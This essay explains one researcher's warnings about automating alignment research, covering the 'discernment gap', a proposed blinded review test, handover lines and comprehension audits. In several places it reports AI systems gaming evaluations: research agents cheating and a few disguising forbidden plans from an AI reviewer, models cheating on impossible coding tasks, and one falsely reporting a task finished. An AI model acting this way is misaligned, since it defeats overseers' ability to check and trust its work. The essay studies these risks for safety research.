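A regulator can order a dangerous model off the market only if somebody can tell it is dangerous. Gil's other main public warning is that AI systems may soon do most of the research used to make that judgement, and that people may not notice when the research is wrong.

OpenAI made automated alignment prominent in 2023 by announcing a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. It planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

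*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how such a plan could work. People first build AI agents that can run experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then help assess each new, more capable generation and do a growing share of the research. Humans hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

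Companies have already made some progress towards this. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026, meaning that Claude does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Lermen (2026) collects forecasts from the companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028.

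### Gil's argument

Gil wrote a governance paper on the problem in mid-2025 and summarised it in an early 2026 post, *Preparing for Automated Alignment*. In the post, Gil calls automated alignment a "risky bet" but thinks the attempt seems good in itself. Without a theoretical breakthrough, AI control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI work they could not easily check alone) may be the best techniques available.

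The argument is that AI systems of roughly human level will probably do useful safety research at first, and people will come to rely on them. But reviewers already miss errors in what AI models produce, and those errors will matter more when the research is about aligning a superintelligence. If the research then goes wrong, the early successes may have left little margin for error.

All of this could happen even if the AI isn't scheming. For example, an AI acting in good faith could design an honesty test that a more capable model passes only because it recognises the test. Gil credits much of the idea to the researcher John Wentworth's argument about "slop", AI work that looks good but isn't.

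Gil used the term "discernment gap" for the growing difficulty of catching subtle but critical errors in AI-generated safety research, though he later doubted that the term had added much to the paper. The term is less useful than the distinction behind it, between control (preventing an AI from deceiving people or taking harmful actions) and discernment (judging whether its research is correct). Even a perfectly obedient AI could produce a flawed safety argument. Gil's 2025 toy project on deceptive coding assistants was about control.

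Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI control, makes a similar distinction. Redwood's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* requires that the AIs people defer to are not scheming and are also good at key tasks, such as aligning the next generation of AIs.

### A line near handover

On governance, Gil proposes deciding in advance where to draw a line, and the post suggests it might be at "near-handover". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes a related proposal, treating the point when AI agents have strong autonomous research abilities as a natural deadline for safety, security and governance measures.

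It may be hard to tell when a company is near Gil's line, because the company could cross it through a series of small efficiency measures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents first assist people, and the tasks that people still do then become bottlenecks. Competition then pushes companies to hand those tasks to AI too, including decisions about safety and release.

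Researchers disagree about whether a precise line would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But some doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One respondent said the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the underlying danger.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a limit based on human understanding instead. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This gives a company something definite to check and would catch researchers who approve work they haven't read. It wouldn't close the discernment gap, because a team can understand a flawed argument and still believe it. The auditors also wouldn't expect researchers to explain the root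 causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the industry understands well.

### The blinded test

Gil also wanted evidence that the discernment gap exists. An appendix to the paper proposed a blinded test in which AI safety researchers receive faulty research outputs, or work with a faulty model, without being told about the fault. If they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be no reason to expect them to find subtler ones.

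Such a test would also have to include sound research, and count false alarms as well as missed flaws. In a hypothetical example, two groups each review 100 AI-written papers, 20 of which contain a serious flaw.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers caught | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sound papers wrongly rejected | 40 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Papers accepted | 44 | 86 |
| Share of accepted papers with a flaw | 9% | 12% |

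Group A missed far fewer flaws than Group B, but it also rejected half of the sound research, and the papers it accepted are only slightly more reliable than Group B's. Missed flaws alone are a poor measure, because a group that rejected every paper would miss none and still be useless.

The balance also depends on how common flaws are. If only two papers in 100 were flawed, Group A, at the same rates, would reject about 51 papers, and fewer than two of those would be flawed. Reviewers under pressure to keep up would soon ignore their own suspicions. Still, Group A's caution could be justified if a single missed flaw might lead a company to release a dangerous model.

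Gil thinks the proposed experiment "mostly doesn't work in its current form", for "various reasons" that the post does not list. One likely difficulty is that people who know they are in a study look harder for mistakes than they would in their normal work. Another is that flaws planted by people may not resemble the mistakes AI systems make.

Gil reports tentative support for the idea from Greenblatt and another AI safety researcher, Daniel Ziegler, but had shown them only an early short pitch. They thought the idea was worth testing, but not necessarily that this experiment would test it well. Gil also sent a version to Open Philanthropy in April 2025, which was willing to consider a grant if the project had the right mentor, but Gil did not have time to pursue it. Gil is still open to collaborators.

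The most similar work Gil knew of was by Marks and colleagues, who had several interpretability teams examine a tampered model. They tested interpretability methods, while Gil wanted to test more generally how well researchers judge AI-made safety work. In a later comment, Gil suggested another use for a tampered model. Control experiments often measure an AI's usefulness by how much work it does when prompted to act honestly. Researchers could instead try to get good work out of a tampered model and compare that work with the untampered model's, although Gil was unsure the result would apply to more capable models.

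*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, reports a newer experiment, similar to Gil's idea, in which people with AI help did not reliably detect sabotage in AI safety research code.

### The case for optimism

Leike has long argued that checking work is easier than producing it. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said this was true of many tasks, "including alignment research". If he is right, people can safely use research they could not have done themselves, much as a mathematician can check a proof they could not have found.

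In January 2026 Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He acknowledged that some earlier models had behaved badly after heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived in evaluations. Leike's optimism was one reason Gil finally published the post about the governance paper. Their views are closer than this suggests, since Leike also said that people still "have to actually keep doing the work", as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

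In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at doing it safely. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could do a great deal of it, and the results could then help automate the conceptual research that is harder to check. He also points out that people can judge the process that produced the research as well as the research itself. For example, a reviewer who can't find the flaw in an argument might still know how often the same AI has been wrong before.

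### What AI researchers achieved in August 2026

The most detailed evidence for the optimists comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. All five agents could see the results and build on each other's code.

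The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

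The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the behaviours.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours per behaviour | Up to eight hours per idea |
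| Attempts scored | About 150 per behaviour | 30 in total |
| Results to learn from | After every attempt | None |
| Cost per hour | About $4 | $150 |

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the AI. The humans could not revise their ideas, and taking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the AI result. On three behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The more telling result is that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

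Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the long-term plan, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by luck, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. Chen and colleagues did not report any method produced by cheating. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

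Chen and colleagues state limits that matter for Gil's argument. All ten behaviours have public tests or automated audits, which only approximate how a model behaves in real use. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also omits the word "well-characterized" from the paper's title, making the result sound broader than it is.

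### When nobody can check the answer

Bowkis and colleagues explain in detail how honest AI research could still end in disaster. They worry about the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next AI system is to be scheming. Producing it involves tasks that have no clear grading criteria and that people misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a far more capable model. An AI trained on human approval of such work learns to produce what people approve of, so its remaining mistakes will be the ones people tend to miss.

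AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current systems already make cruder errors. According to developer figures they cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily, but this will become more difficult as the research gets harder.

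An assessment can be wrong even when no individual paper contains a mistake. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that ten papers support the claim that a model is safe, each has a one in ten chance of being misleading, and the claim fails only if all ten mislead. If their errors are independent, the chance that the claim fails is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. AI researchers with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

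Human scientists make systematic errors too. Physicists once believed in a light-carrying ether, and repeated experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe way to correct errors through repeated experiments. If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, it may learn of the mistake only after releasing the model.

Chen and colleagues accept this argument and cite it as a reason for choosing tasks that a benchmark can score. Their experiment worked because it did not depend on people noticing subtle errors, so the results do little to address Gil's warning. Results this good could also encourage the complacency that Gil fears.

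Whether AI can be trusted to do alignment research depends on whether systems that learn from tasks people can check will also do good work on tasks people can't check. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer responds to the worry about sloppy AI research by noting that agents are not catastrophically dangerous until their abilities extend to complex tasks, so the abilities of dangerous agents must have carried over somehow. That is a good reason to expect capable researchers, but an AI capable of excellent research could still produce work that is only persuasive.

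Clymer suggests training an AI without alignment research from 2020 to 2025, then seeing how much of it the AI can rediscover. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test closer to Gil's, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Both tests would give better evidence than another benchmark score, but they can't show how an AI would handle a problem no human has solved.

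### Gil on caution and pausing

Gil's website describes the aim as making automated alignment go well "or pausing before it fails". Gil compares AI with medical trials and gain-of-function research, where society already accepts delays for safety, which suggests that a pause in AI might be acceptable too.

The comparison with medical trials is limited. Doctors can stop a trial when patients get worse, but Gil's argument implies that failing alignment research may look much like successful research. Pausing in time would therefore require a warning sign that does not depend on reviewers spotting the error, which is a good reason to set the threshold for pausing before handover.

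Somebody also has to act on the warning. In another comment, Gil admitted to becoming "a bit complacent" and forgetting earlier signs that AI models could help people make biological weapons. Gil wrote that the EU could in theory ban such models or demand more safeguards, but that the Code of Practice doesn't provide enough enforcement power to do this cleanly.

Gil found similar pessimism among newcomers to the field. In the Pivotal discussion session, about two thirds of the fellows doubted current methods. Gil guessed that at least half of them did not know about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Gil took this as a sign that people can see why the problem is hard without knowing the theory in detail.

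The exercise was informal and involved a small group that had chosen to work on AI safety, so it is weak evidence about the problem itself. The statement was also about current methods, so a fellow could doubt those and still expect AI researchers to find better ones.
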